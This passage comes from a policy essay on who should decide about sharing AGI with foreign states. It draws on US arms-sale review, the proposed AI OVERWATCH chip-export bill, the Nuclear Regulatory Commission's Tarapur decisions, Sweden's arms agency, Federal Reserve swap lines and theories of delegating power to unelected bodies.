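Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. Its influence comes mostly from the informal review stage, when a senior member can place a hold on a sale by asking the State Department to wait. Senator Robert Menendez long delayed a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey this way. Such a hold represents the country's voters poorly, since only New Jersey's had elected him. Hamilton's worry about bribery also applies, because in 2024 a jury convicted Menendez of taking bribes, partly in return for using his office to help Egypt. The State Department honors holds only as a courtesy. In February 2025 it went ahead with sales to Israel while Gregory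 Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was still objecting.

The record is awkward for premise 2 because, although an elected official has always made the final decision, some sales went ahead despite opposition from majorities of both elected houses. A supporter of the premise who values the President's accountability can accept that, but one who thinks foreign policy needs the agreement of the people's representatives has reason to be dissatisfied with section 36.

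### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would let Congress review AI chip exports in a similar way. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes this review as the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

The most detailed version of Mast's plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It applies to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries under a US arms embargo. The amendment would also cover a data centre in Malaysia if its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China.

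Even a law that names as few states as this one can quickly become outdated. The original bill also named "the Maduro regime of Venezuela", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. American forces captured Nicolás Maduro weeks later, and the June text does not name Venezuela.

The amendment sorts data-centre chips into two classes by total processing performance:

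- Covered chips include those that score at least 4,800, and less powerful ones that pack a lot of performance into a small area or move data very fast. Exporters would need a licence for each deal, and Congress would review it.
- Restricted chips score at least 21,000, or at least 4,800 if they first went on sale after 1 January 2026. (Another test catches smaller chips with very high performance for their size.) Commerce would have to refuse every licence.

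Nvidia's H200, which scores a little under 16,000, would be covered, and its newer Blackwell data-centre chips would be restricted.

At least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips, Commerce would send two congressional committees the application, the number of chips and the name of the buyer. Commerce would have to certify that the buyer did not and would not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a listed country. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or harm the American lead in installed computing power. The committees would receive the analysis behind these certifications, along with any dissenting assessment by the Director of National Intelligence.

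Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. "Enacting" means that the President has signed the resolution or Congress has overridden his veto, so a President who opposed it could use up much of the period by delaying. For submissions between 10 July and 7 September, the amendment extends the notice to 60 days to allow for the summer recess, but the clause on blocking still gives Congress only 30 days.

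The comparison with arms sales is also less exact than FDD Action suggests. Under Section 36, a single senator can force a vote on a resolution if the committee ignores it, but Mast's text has no such rule. Without it, the power to block adds little, because a joint resolution is a law and Congress can always pass a law. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) with four colleagues in April. Their bill leaves out the blocking clause but keeps the certifications and the 30-day wait.

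Advance notice to committees could matter even on its own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mast released records that month of licences Commerce had approved by 11 May. The licences covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by 11 May. Under either version of the bill, committees would have seen each licence a month before Commerce approved it.

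### From committee to the defence bill

Mast's committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had attacked it the week before. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that he endorsed a post saying the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". Here a presidential adviser was using the one-voice argument against an elected legislature. Mast replied that he was supporting Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips and that the administration had given technical help with the revised text.

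Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted "present", objected that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator, and told his colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted the review at the start of the licensing process so that it would not hold up production.

An episode from 1998 partly supports his warning. After reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list. A former congressman who voted for the move writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He is arguing against the chip bills, and other things also affected the satellite market. But Congress did reverse most of the change, although not until the end of 2012. An official who had made the same mistake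 by regulation could have corrected it much sooner.

In July, supporters attached the bill to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, lists an 18-month ban on sending the most advanced chips to the listed countries, certifications to Congress and an end to blanket licences, but does not mention a power to block.

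Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, taking control from January 2027, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is some evidence that voters can hold a legislature to account over AI even when they cannot remove the President, though many may have been thinking more about data centres near their homes than about exports. The White House also began to take part, adding provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, but it did not endorse the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

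On 3 December Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee became the last leader to agree to include the measure in the final defence bill. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, reports a ban of at least 18 months, limits on remote access and few late changes. Lau and colleagues had described the November draft as a permanent ban, so the drafts may have differed. Eastland does not mention a power for Congress to block licences. When Scott agreed, the leaders had not released the final text, and the bill still needed votes in both houses and the President's signature.

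A veto looked unlikely. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, reasons that Trump wants the military spending in the bill and will have to accept the rest. Bundling helps Congress overcome a President's opposition, but it blurs responsibility, because a member who votes for the whole defence bill can tell voters that they supported or opposed the part on chips.

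### Chips but not models

Mast's amendment and the Senate bill cover chips and products that contain them. Neither would require a licence or a notice to Congress for sending model weights abroad or letting a foreign government use a model over a network. As Eastland describes them, the later provisions on remote access are about Chinese AI companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. If Commerce approved the export of an AGI system's weights to a foreign defence ministry, the act would give Congress no chance to object.

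The bill's choice of countries leaves an equally large gap. The United States is least likely to share AGI with the countries on the list and most likely to share it with allies such as Britain and Japan, which are not on it. The bill makes exports to allies easier, since American companies that met security standards could install chips in most countries not on the list without the usual licence, as long as they kept ownership and control. Arms-sale law, by contrast, gives Congress notice of large sales even to allies, though the waiting period is shorter.

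The President decides what counts as a military item under the Arms Export Control Act. If he included AGI weights, section 36 would apply to large sales of them. But the threshold is based on price, which is a poor guide to the importance of a file that costs almost nothing to copy. If the government gave the weights to an ally for free, it would have no sale to report under section 36.

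## Independent bodies that already decide what foreign states receive

Several democracies have let unelected bodies decide what foreign states may have, which makes Premise 2 look weaker. American commissions have ruled on nuclear exports, a Swedish agency licenses arms sales, and the Federal Reserve has chosen which foreign central banks could borrow dollars from it. Most of these bodies can be overridden in some form, with the Federal Reserve's loans as the main exception.

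### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The President appoints the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members to staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent. The commission mainly regulates American nuclear power stations, but it also licenses exports of reactors and nuclear fuel to countries that have a section 123 agreement with the United States. By statute, the President may dismiss a commissioner only for cause, though *Trump v. Slaughter* probably ended that protection.

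Congress set out the licensing procedure in 1978, in section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires these steps:

1. The Secretary of State tells the Commission that, in the executive's judgement, the export will not harm American defence and security. The executive normally has 60 days to reach this judgement, and the Commission cannot issue a licence without it.
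2. The Commission decides whether the export meets the criteria in the statute. If it does, the Commission must grant the licence.
3. If the Commission cannot find that the criteria are met, it publishes its reasons and any separate opinions, and sends the application to the President.
4. The President may authorise the export by executive order if he determines that withholding it would seriously damage American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, or would otherwise endanger defence and security.
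5. He sends the order to Congress and explains why the export should go ahead despite the Commission's decision. Congress has 60 days of continuous session to block it by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the President cannot veto.

The President can also take over a case if the Commission has not decided within 120 days, but he has to wait longer if the executive has not yet answered the Commission's questions.

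The next section of the act lists the criteria, most of which concern what the recipient will do. The recipient must accept international inspection of the material, keep it secure and never use it for an explosive device. It must also get American approval before passing the material to another country or reprocessing it, which means separating out the plutonium. From March 1980, a country without recognised nuclear weapons also had to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear facilities, including those that used nothing American.

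The Commission therefore can't send anything abroad against the executive's wishes. It can refuse an export that the executive supports, but the President can reverse the refusal.

### Uranium for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States promised to supply Tarapur, a nuclear power station near Bombay, with fuel for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor, and would not open all its facilities to inspectors. In April 1978, weeks after section 126 became law, the commissioners split evenly over a fuel shipment, and President Carter authorised it. The House voted 227 to 181 against blocking the shipment, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 1172*.

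In 1980 the Commission faced a harder case, with seven applications pending. Two were for a total of 39.7 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and five were for replacement parts. The State Department recommended approving them all, but on 16 May the Commission refused by a vote of 4 to 0. The fifth commissioner was absent but would have agreed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) gives the reasons for the refusal.

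Much of the dispute was about which exports the new inspection requirement covered. The State Department argued that it did not cover fuel applications filed before 10 September 1979 if the exporter had reasonably expected to ship before 10 March 1980. The commissioners thought Congress had meant it to apply to every export after 10 March, whenever the exporter had applied. They also doubted India's promises about the American fuel it already had. They said they had decided only that they could not make the findings the law required, and that their refusal was not a recommendation for or against the exports.

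Chairman John Ahearne's separate opinion suggests that the Commission did more than interpret the law. In March 1979 he had voted for an earlier shipment, partly because India's government under Morarji Desai had turned away from nuclear weapons. By May 1980 Indira Gandhi was prime minister and had not ruled out further "peaceful" nuclear experiments, and Ahearne could no longer find that India met the criteria. An unelected official had changed his decision because he trusted Gandhi's government less than Desai's, which is hard to call anything but a judgement about foreign policy.

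Commissioner Victor Gilinsky warned that other countries would ask for the same exemption if India got one. He pointed out that Tarapur already had enough fuel to run until the beginning of 1983. India had made clear that if American supplies stopped, it would consider itself free to reprocess 200 tons of used fuel, which contained more than a ton of plutonium. Gilinsky concluded from this that India had not given the firm promise the law required.

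Carter (1980) used the same fact to support the opposite decision in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*. He authorised all seven exports on 19 June, and told Congress that supplying the fuel would avoid giving India grounds to claim that the United States had broken their agreement. He also wanted closer ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter and Gilinsky could agree about how India would behave and still decide differently, because the Commission had to judge whether India's promises met the criteria, while the President had to judge whether refusing would do more harm.

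On 18 September the House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which relies on a newspaper report. (The League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) gives 299 to 98.) The administration lobbied hard in the Senate, and Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. On 24 September the Senate rejected the resolution 48 to 46, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948*. The export could go ahead because blocking it required both houses to disapprove.

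By the House figures in the Historian's account, 344 members of Congress voted to stop the shipment and 146 to allow it. If section 126 had required Congress to approve the President's order, the shipment would have failed. The Commission's refusal had no lasting legal effect, but it meant Carter had to justify the export in public and take responsibility for it himself.

The procedure also had a weakness, because the State Department told the commissioners before they voted that Carter was ready to authorise the export if they refused. Gilinsky complained that the administration had committed itself to ignoring their view of the law before hearing it. The executive was also partly to blame for the delay. The Commission had asked in August 1979 how the change of government in India affected the case, and the executive took almost nine months to reply.

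Congress has since lost much of its power over the last step. After *INS v. Chadha*, a court would probably not enforce a concurrent resolution. Carter had already told Congress that he doubted such provisions were constitutional. In 2008 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in section 129, which deals with ending nuclear exports, with a joint resolution, according to the U.S. Code's *Subchapter X—International Activities*. Section 126 still provides for a concurrent resolution. If a President overrides the Commission today, Congress can probably stop him only by passing a new law, which he could veto.

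The Commission also has less say over nuclear know-how than over fuel. The Secretary of Energy, a cabinet member, decides whether Americans may help build reactors abroad or transfer certain nuclear technology. The Secretary needs the State Department's agreement but only has to consult the Commission. AGI model weights and training methods are more like this technology than like uranium, because the recipient can copy them.

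### Isotopes for Norway

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an earlier independent body, had more freedom to decide for itself. Congress created it in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme, including weapons production. The President appointed its five civilian members and could remove them only for cause. The 1946 act banned exports of fissionable material, but the AEC could distribute radioactive isotopes, which its reactors made as by-products. Scientists used tiny quantities of these isotopes to trace chemical and biological processes.

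In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) voted 4 to 1 to supply isotopes to researchers abroad. Lewis Strauss, the only dissenter, thought the isotopes might help other countries' military or industrial programmes and that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not permit the exports. President Truman announced the programme himself, in a message to a cancer research congress that September, so the AEC's decision had the public support of an elected President.

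The same argument arose again in 1949, when the AEC sent about a millicurie of radioactive iron to Norway's defence research establishment for a study of how iron moves through steel at high temperatures. Strauss objected that better steel could be useful in weapons and that the work looked like the industrial research the act was meant to keep in the United States. Norway was already an ally, having just signed the North Atlantic Treaty.

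Senator Bourke Hickenlooper took up the complaint as part of a wider attack on the AEC's management. At hearings before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the AEC's scientific advisers, ridiculed the idea that the isotopes were dangerous, saying that people could use a shovel or a bottle of beer for atomic energy too. The committee's majority rejected Hickenlooper's charges of mismanagement that autumn, and the exports continued.

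Strauss was probably wrong about the danger but right that the distinction between medicine and military research was weaker than the programme's supporters had suggested. The case is some evidence that an expert majority can decide sensibly about foreign recipients, and that a legislature can examine its decisions without taking over the work. It gives little support for delegating larger decisions, because Congress had already barred the AEC from exporting bombs and fissionable material, leaving it free to send samples too small to change the balance of power between states.

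### Patents and the President's sixty days

The US International Trade Commission (ITC) rules on what foreign companies may send into the United States. It has six members with nine-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, it can bar imports that infringe American patents, but it must first consider how doing so would affect public health, competition, American production and consumers.

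The ITC then sends its order to the President, who has 60 days to disapprove it for policy reasons. If he does nothing, the order becomes final. Since 2005 the US Trade Representative, a presidential appointee, has exercised this power on the President's behalf.

In June 2013 the ITC barred some older iPhones and iPads because they infringed a patent owned by the South Korean company Samsung. Phones needed the patented technology to work on 3G networks, and Samsung had promised to license such patents on fair terms. On 3 August the Trade Representative, Michael Froman, disapproved the order, the first time the executive had done this since 1987. He was concerned that the owner of an essential patent could use the threat of an import ban to demand excessive fees.

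South Korea's government expressed concern about the decision. Two months later Froman let the ITC bar some Samsung products in a case Apple had brought. The patents in Apple's case were not essential to a standard, so he had a reason to treat the cases differently, but the two decisions together looked bad in Seoul. When an independent commission rules against a foreign company, the government can tell that company's home state that it did not choose the outcome, but it loses that defence once it starts overriding the commission.

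The ITC is weak evidence about sharing AGI, because it settles disputes between companies and decides what Americans receive from abroad. Its procedure is more useful as a model. An elected President has a fixed period to object to a decision, which takes effect if he does nothing. This would suit many subscriptions to a remote AI service better than a transfer of model weights, which seems to need more than a President's silence.

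### Sweden's arms export agency

Since 1996 Sweden has gone further than the United States in letting an agency decide on arms exports. The Inspectorate of Strategic Products issues the licences, and ministers can't tell it how to decide a particular case. The Swedish constitution protects government agencies in general from such instructions when they apply the law to a person or company.

The guidelines the Inspectorate applies are explicitly about foreign policy. An export should meet a need of the Swedish armed forces or otherwise serve Sweden's security, and it must not conflict with the principles and aims of Swedish foreign policy. Since 2018 the agency has also had to weigh how democratic the recipient country is. Sweden would be a clear counterexample to premise 2 if that premise described how democracies behave.

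Elected politicians still have two ways to take part. Before important decisions, the agency's director-general consults the Export Control Council, whose members represent the parties in parliament. The council meets in private and gives advice, and the foreign ministry gives its view of the recipient country. The director-general must also refer a case to the government if it raises a question of principle or is otherwise especially important, and ministers then decide it collectively.

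Sweden's dealings with Turkey show how closely such an agency may follow government policy without being instructed to. In October 2019, after Turkish forces attacked Kurdish-led fighters in northern Syria, the Inspectorate withdrew existing licences for arms exports to Turkey. In 2022 Sweden applied to join NATO. Turkey, as a member, could block the application, and it wanted the restrictions lifted. That June, the Swedish government signed a memorandum with Turkey and Finland in which it confirmed that it had no arms embargo on Turkey and promised to adapt its export rules for NATO allies.

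The Inspectorate approved new exports to Turkey in September, explaining that Sweden's application to NATO had strengthened the defence and security reasons for allowing them. Sweden's security interests really had changed, so the agency may have applied its guidelines honestly, but the outcome would have looked the same if it had been giving the government what it needed.

On the first reading, Sweden's system partly answers Locke's fear of two commands over foreign affairs. An agency that has to apply the country's foreign policy will usually change its decisions when the policy changes, even without an order. On the second reading, the agency did not stay independent when its independence became a disadvantage. The system also depends on the director-general to notice which cases raise questions of principle. A director-general who mistook a dangerous AGI transfer for an ordinary licence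 case could decide it without ministers.

### Dollars for foreign central banks

In 2008 the Federal Reserve chose among foreign states more independently than any of these bodies. Banks around the world had borrowed dollars, and many could no longer renew their loans after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed that September. Foreign central banks could not print dollars, so the Federal Reserve lent dollars to some of them through swap lines.

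Under a swap line, a foreign central bank hands over its own currency and receives dollars of equal value for a fixed period of up to three months. It lends the dollars to banks in its own country. At the end of the period, it returns the dollars with interest and gets its currency back at the original exchange rate. If one of those banks fails to repay, the foreign central bank bears the loss.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which also sets American interest rates, decides who gets a swap line. Its voting members are the Federal Reserve's governors and five of the regional bank presidents. Voters have even less say over the presidents than over the governors, because the regional banks' directors choose the presidents, subject to the governors' approval.

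According to the transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), the Fed already had dollar swap lines with nine central banks in rich economies, which had borrowed nearly 500 billion dollars. Its staff proposed adding lines of 30 billion dollars each for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore.

Nathan Sheets, the staff economist who presented the proposal, gave three tests for choosing countries. The economy had to be large and important to the world financial system, its government's policies had to be sound, so that its trouble came mainly from abroad, and the line had to be likely to help. Iceland had asked for one or two billion dollars, but its banks owed about 170 billion and people had lost confidence in them. The staff recommended against the line because they concluded it would do too little.

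Other countries had asked too, but their names are redacted in the published transcript. *Bankers' Trust* lists Iceland, India and Indonesia among the countries the Federal Reserve refused, and Quartz's *Behind the scenes during the Federal Reserve’s wildest year* names Indonesia and Turkey. Sheets told the committee that the staff had done everything possible to discourage further requests. He admitted that any line between countries would be partly arbitrary. He thought India came closest to qualifying, but its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world.

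Besides economic tests, the discussion included the sorts of reasons a foreign minister might give. Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas regional bank and a former trade negotiator, described Mexico as a "national security risk" and Brazil as "the dodgiest of the lot", though he supported lines for both. He argued for South Korea partly because he thought it was underrepresented in discussions of its region. The only other country he would consider was Chile, because of its role in the Americas.

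The Federal Reserve's staff had consulted senior officials at the Treasury and the State Department, and its chairman, Ben Bernanke, had spoken to both secretaries. Both departments agreed with the choice of the four countries, on diplomatic as well as economic grounds, and thought the Federal Reserve should probably stop there. Their officials warned that more lines could bring a flood of requests and political pressure.

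Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia regional bank, disliked the consultation. If the committee had to ask the State Department which countries it could help, he said, "I'm not sure those are the criteria we want to be using." His objection is close to premise 1, but comes from the opposite side. If the choice was about foreign relations, a central bank should not have been making it, and if it was about financial stability, diplomats should not have been influencing it.

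The transcript does not show how much influence the two departments had. Bernanke reported that they agreed, and nobody claimed that they could veto a line. The committee approved all four. *Statement by U.S. Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Federal Reserve* welcomed "the decisions by the Federal Reserve". Because the departments had approved of the countries in advance, the case can't show what the committee would have done if the Secretary of State had objected to one.

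The new lines had more safeguards than those for richer economies. Each central bank could draw only five billion dollars at a time, needed the approval of a small subcommittee, and had to announce each draw publicly. The Federal Reserve held the borrower's currency. If the borrower defaulted, the New York regional bank could also seize other assets the borrower kept there. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston regional bank, pointed out that a government planning to default could withdraw those assets first. Sheets replied that the government would have to act quickly, since no loan would last more than three months.

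South Korea and Mexico drew on their swap lines and repaid the money with interest, while Brazil and Singapore never used theirs. In 2010 Congress ordered an audit of the Federal Reserve's crisis lending and the publication of its details. Congress learned exactly what the committee had done and still let it keep the power to make swaps, which is fairly good evidence that elected politicians accepted the arrangement. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve reopened lines with all four countries.

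The United States can also make such loans under political control. In October 2025 the Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line from a fund that the Treasury Secretary manages with the President's approval. President Trump made clear that American generosity depended on how well the party of his ally, President Javier Milei, did in that month's elections. Supporters of premise 2 can point out that everyone knew who had made the choice. Opponents can reply that Sheets's three tests were a better way to lend public money.

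### Who has the last word

The table sets out who controls these decisions and how each dispute ended.

| Body | What it decides | Standard | Who can overrule it | Result of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Exports of reactors and nuclear fuel | Criteria in the statute | The President, subject to Congress | Carter reversed the 1980 refusal, and Congress failed to stop him |
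| Atomic Energy Commission, 1940s | Exports of research isotopes | Its own judgement, within the 1946 act | Congress, by changing the law | Exports continued after the hearings of 1949 |
| International Trade Commission | Bans on imports that infringe patents | Patent law and the public interest | The President, within 60 days | Froman cancelled the ban on Apple products |
| Sweden's Inspectorate of Strategic Products | Arms export licences | Security and foreign policy guidelines | Ministers decide cases that the agency refers to them | The agency resumed exports to Turkey after the government changed course |
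| Federal Reserve | Dollar loans to foreign central banks | Financial stability | Congress, by changing the law | The four lines went ahead and the borrowers repaid |

The President could also reject the Civil Aeronautics Board's decisions on foreign air routes. Legislatures have mostly kept a way for elected officials to intervene when an independent body handles something as dangerous as reactor fuel or weapons. Where officials can't intervene, the body has supplied trace quantities of isotopes or made short-term loans. Five or six cases, most of them American, can't establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if lawmakers worried most about irreversible mistakes.

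In the Tarapur case, the House objected to President Carter's override by a margin of three to one, and his critics thought the unelected commissioners had followed the will of Congress more faithfully than he had. Still, the override made an elected President responsible for sending the uranium, and voters could hold that against him in the election six weeks after the Senate vote.

The direction of an override also matters. Under section 126, uranium can leave the country only if the executive wants it to, whether or not the Commission agrees. The Commission adds a chance to refuse and an obligation to explain. A supporter of premise 2 could comfortably accept a similar body for AGI, since it could never force a transfer on an unwilling President. The Swedish agency has more power because it can approve weapons exports without a minister's decision, unless it recognises that ministers should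 decide the case.

The Federal Reserve is an exception to the pattern if premise 2 means that unelected officials should never choose among foreign states. Its officials chose four countries to lend to, refused others, and discussed foreign relations while deciding. No elected official had to approve the loans. Anyone who accepts them as legitimate has to reject this strict form of the premise.

A narrower version of the claim holds, because the Federal Reserve could limit its potential losses by lending in instalments and holding security, and it was repaid within months. Even so, it could not undo every effect of its choices. In October 2008 Iceland, a NATO member, asked Russia for a loan of four billion euros after failing to get dollars from the Federal Reserve. Russia never made the loan, but the Federal Reserve's view of Iceland's creditworthiness had given a rival state an opening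 for a few weeks.

The nearest equivalent to a swap line would be remote access to an AGI system for three months at a time, with a limit on use and no automatic renewal. The comparison is imperfect because a borrower returns the dollars, whereas a user of AGI keeps whatever it has learned or built. The comparison fails for model weights. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have sold Brazilian assets to cover an unpaid loan, but no collateral from Brazil would remove its government's ability to run a model it had copied.

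## Whether sharing AGI passes the tests for delegation

Legislatures have let unelected bodies choose among foreign states mainly where the country could recover from a mistake or a politician could step in. That pattern may reflect habit as much as good judgement. Theories of delegation can help us assess it, because they are attempts to explain when voters are better off if politicians give up a decision.

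### Expertise and credibility

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote mostly about the European Union, distinguished two reasons why politicians delegate power. They may do it for efficiency, because they lack the time or knowledge to decide well, or for credibility, because nobody believes their promises about what they will do later.

These reasons call for different kinds of delegate. A minister who wants expertise needs people who share his aims and follow his instructions, but one who wants others to believe a promise needs someone who will refuse when he later tries to break it. Majone (2001), in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, therefore puts the fiduciary principle at the centre of how independent bodies should work. Under this principle, their members hold power as trustees for a stated purpose, not as servants of the government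 of the day.

Majone (2000) applied this reasoning to the European Commission. He thought the Commission's commitments were becoming less credible as it grew more political and more dependent on the European Parliament, and he proposed giving more power to independent European agencies.

Legislators do not always leave a delegate fairly free when they delegate to make a promise believable, although the theory suggests they should. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that legal constraints on the Commission were generally more associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. A legislature that set up an AGI board to reassure allies might likewise impose so many conditions on it that the allies gained little.

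### Re-election and reputation

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), by the economists Alesina and Tabellini, compares an elected politician with a senior official such as a central bank governor. In the paper's model, a policy's result is y = θ + a, where θ is the policymaker's ability and a is effort. Nobody, including the policymaker, knows θ in advance, but it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Effort places a burden on the policymaker, C(a), which rises faster the harder they work. Outsiders see the result but can't tell how much of it came from ability.

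The official and the politician want different things:

- The official maximises α·E[E(θ | x)] − C(a). Here x is performance against the goals of the organisation, and α is the value of a reputation for talent. He wants people who look at his record to think him as able as possible.
- The politician maximises β·Pr(u ≥ W) − C(a). Here u is the voters' welfare, W is the level they expect from a challenger, and β is the value of holding office. He wants to clear the threshold for re-election, and gains nothing by clearing it easily.

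In the simplest version, x and u both equal y. The official then works until the marginal cost of effort equals α, and the politician until it equals β/(σ√(2π)). If ability varies widely, the result depends more on ability, and extra effort does less for a politician's chance of re-election. Officials therefore do better at tasks where ability matters most and varies a lot, and politicians at tasks where effort matters more and most people have the required skills.

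*Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) extended the comparison to policymakers with several tasks. Politicians do better if public preferences may change, or if the policymaker has to compensate losers or combine several policies. Officials do better if politicians would be tempted to break promises or neglect the long term, or if vested interests have a lot at stake. The point about changing preferences assumes that the law must fix an official's mission in advance, while a politician can respond to what voters want now.

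An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between these effects. Suppose that α and β are both 1 and that the disutility of effort a is a²/2. The official then puts in 1 unit of effort, while the politician puts in about 0.8 units if σ is 0.5 and about 0.4 if σ is 1. But if the legislature tells a board to spread American AGI among friendly countries, the public may care only about keeping AGI away from rivals by the time the board acts, and the board's effort is then wasted.

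| Spread of ability (σ) | Chance that the public still wants the mission | Official's expected useful effort | Politician's useful effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the smaller spread, the official is the better choice only if the mission has more than about an 80 per cent chance of remaining the right one. Voters who dislike risk would want a higher chance. These results depend heavily on the assumption that a reputation is worth as much as office. If β were 2, the politician would be the better choice in all three rows. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for deciding close cases.

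In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a longer draft revised in 2005, Alesina and Tabellini (2003) conclude that monetary policy meets many of the conditions for delegation and foreign policy does not. They argue that the criteria for good foreign policy are vague and unstable, and they see less benefit in insulating it from politics. The original version mentions how American preferences changed after 11 September 2001. Their conclusion supports premise 2, but they treat foreign policy as one task, which leaves open whether parts of it would pass the tests for delegation.

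They also argue that politicians prefer to keep powers that help them build winning coalitions or attract campaign contributions, whether or not voters benefit. So the fact that politicians run foreign policy nearly everywhere is weak evidence that they should.

### Tucker's seven conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out a stricter test in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the passage. After wide public debate, a legislature may give a policy to an independent agency only if all of these conditions hold:

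1. Legislators can say precisely what the goal is.
2. The public's preferences are fairly steady, and the problem imposes a large cost on society.
3. Politicians would struggle to make others believe that they will stick to the agreed policy.
4. There is good reason for confidence in the agency's tools, and the field has experts who do not work for the agency.
5. The agency will not face major decisions about who gains and loses or about social values, or decisions that substantially change who holds political power.
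6. Committees of the legislature are able to supervise the agency's work and to check separately whether the policy as a whole is succeeding.
7. The agency's policymakers can earn enough public respect for it to help keep them loyal to the goal.

Tucker argues that expertise alone does not qualify a task for delegation, because experts can advise politicians, who then decide. Alesina and Tabellini, by contrast, count the need for unusual ability as a reason to prefer officials. Tucker's objection seems right for AGI, as long as politicians listen to the advice and can judge its quality.

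### Goals, preferences and expertise

A legislature could tell a board to share model weights whenever this makes the country safer, but nobody could check afterwards whether the board had obeyed. If Japan received the weights and five peaceful years followed, the transfer might have helped to keep the peace, made no difference, or created a danger that had yet to appear. Legislators could measure something narrower, such as thefts of weights from recipients. But officials who want a good record concentrate on the goal the law sets, so a board judged only on thefts would do best by refusing to share with any ally.

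Goals for remote access are easier to set. A legislature could require a board to answer applications within 30 days and could track interruptions and known misuse. For testing by foreign safety institutes, it could count the dangerous flaws that testers found before launch and any leaks of what they learned. These figures would leave out undetected misuse and leaks. Money and Banking describes a similar difficulty with the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability, which has no numerical goal in law and relies on confidential information about individual firms.

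Public preferences about sharing model weights are not settled. In under two years, American policy on AI exports moved from President Biden's ranking of countries to President Trump's bargains with individual governments. Most voters probably have no opinion on export licences, so they may not have changed their minds, but a board would still have had no agreed policy to carry out. In his slides *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) contrasts environmental policy with financial stability on whether preferences are settled. Almost everyone wants to avoid a banking collapse, but people disagree about how much to pay for a cleaner environment. Sharing weights is more like environmental policy, because people disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of an alliance.

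However, attitudes to a single ally can be steadier than attitudes to foreign policy in general. The United States has shared nuclear weapon designs with Britain since 1958, under Presidents of both parties. If Americans felt as settled about sharing AGI with Britain, sharing the weights with Britain might pass this test. But the main decision would then already be made, and a board would have little left to decide.

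Voters' preferences about remote access are probably stable for ordinary customers in friendly countries and unstable for China. Few would object to finding dangerous flaws before a model goes on sale, though they might disagree about which foreign governments should help look for them.

Experts can answer part of each question. When the question is whether to share model weights, they can determine whether an ally can keep the weights secure, but not whether it will still be friendly in ten years. Alesina and Tabellini observe that hard foreign policy decisions often require general rather than specialised ability. Their single-task model would still give such decisions to officials if ability varied enough, so their case for giving foreign policy to politicians depends on changing preferences rather than skill.

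Technical judgement counts for more with remote access. Specialists can recognise when a customer is copying a model through its answers, or assess whether a way around its safeguards is dangerous, but they have no special authority on which countries deserve trust. With safety testing, the main questions are whether a foreign institute's staff are competent and can keep secrets, and experts can answer most of those.

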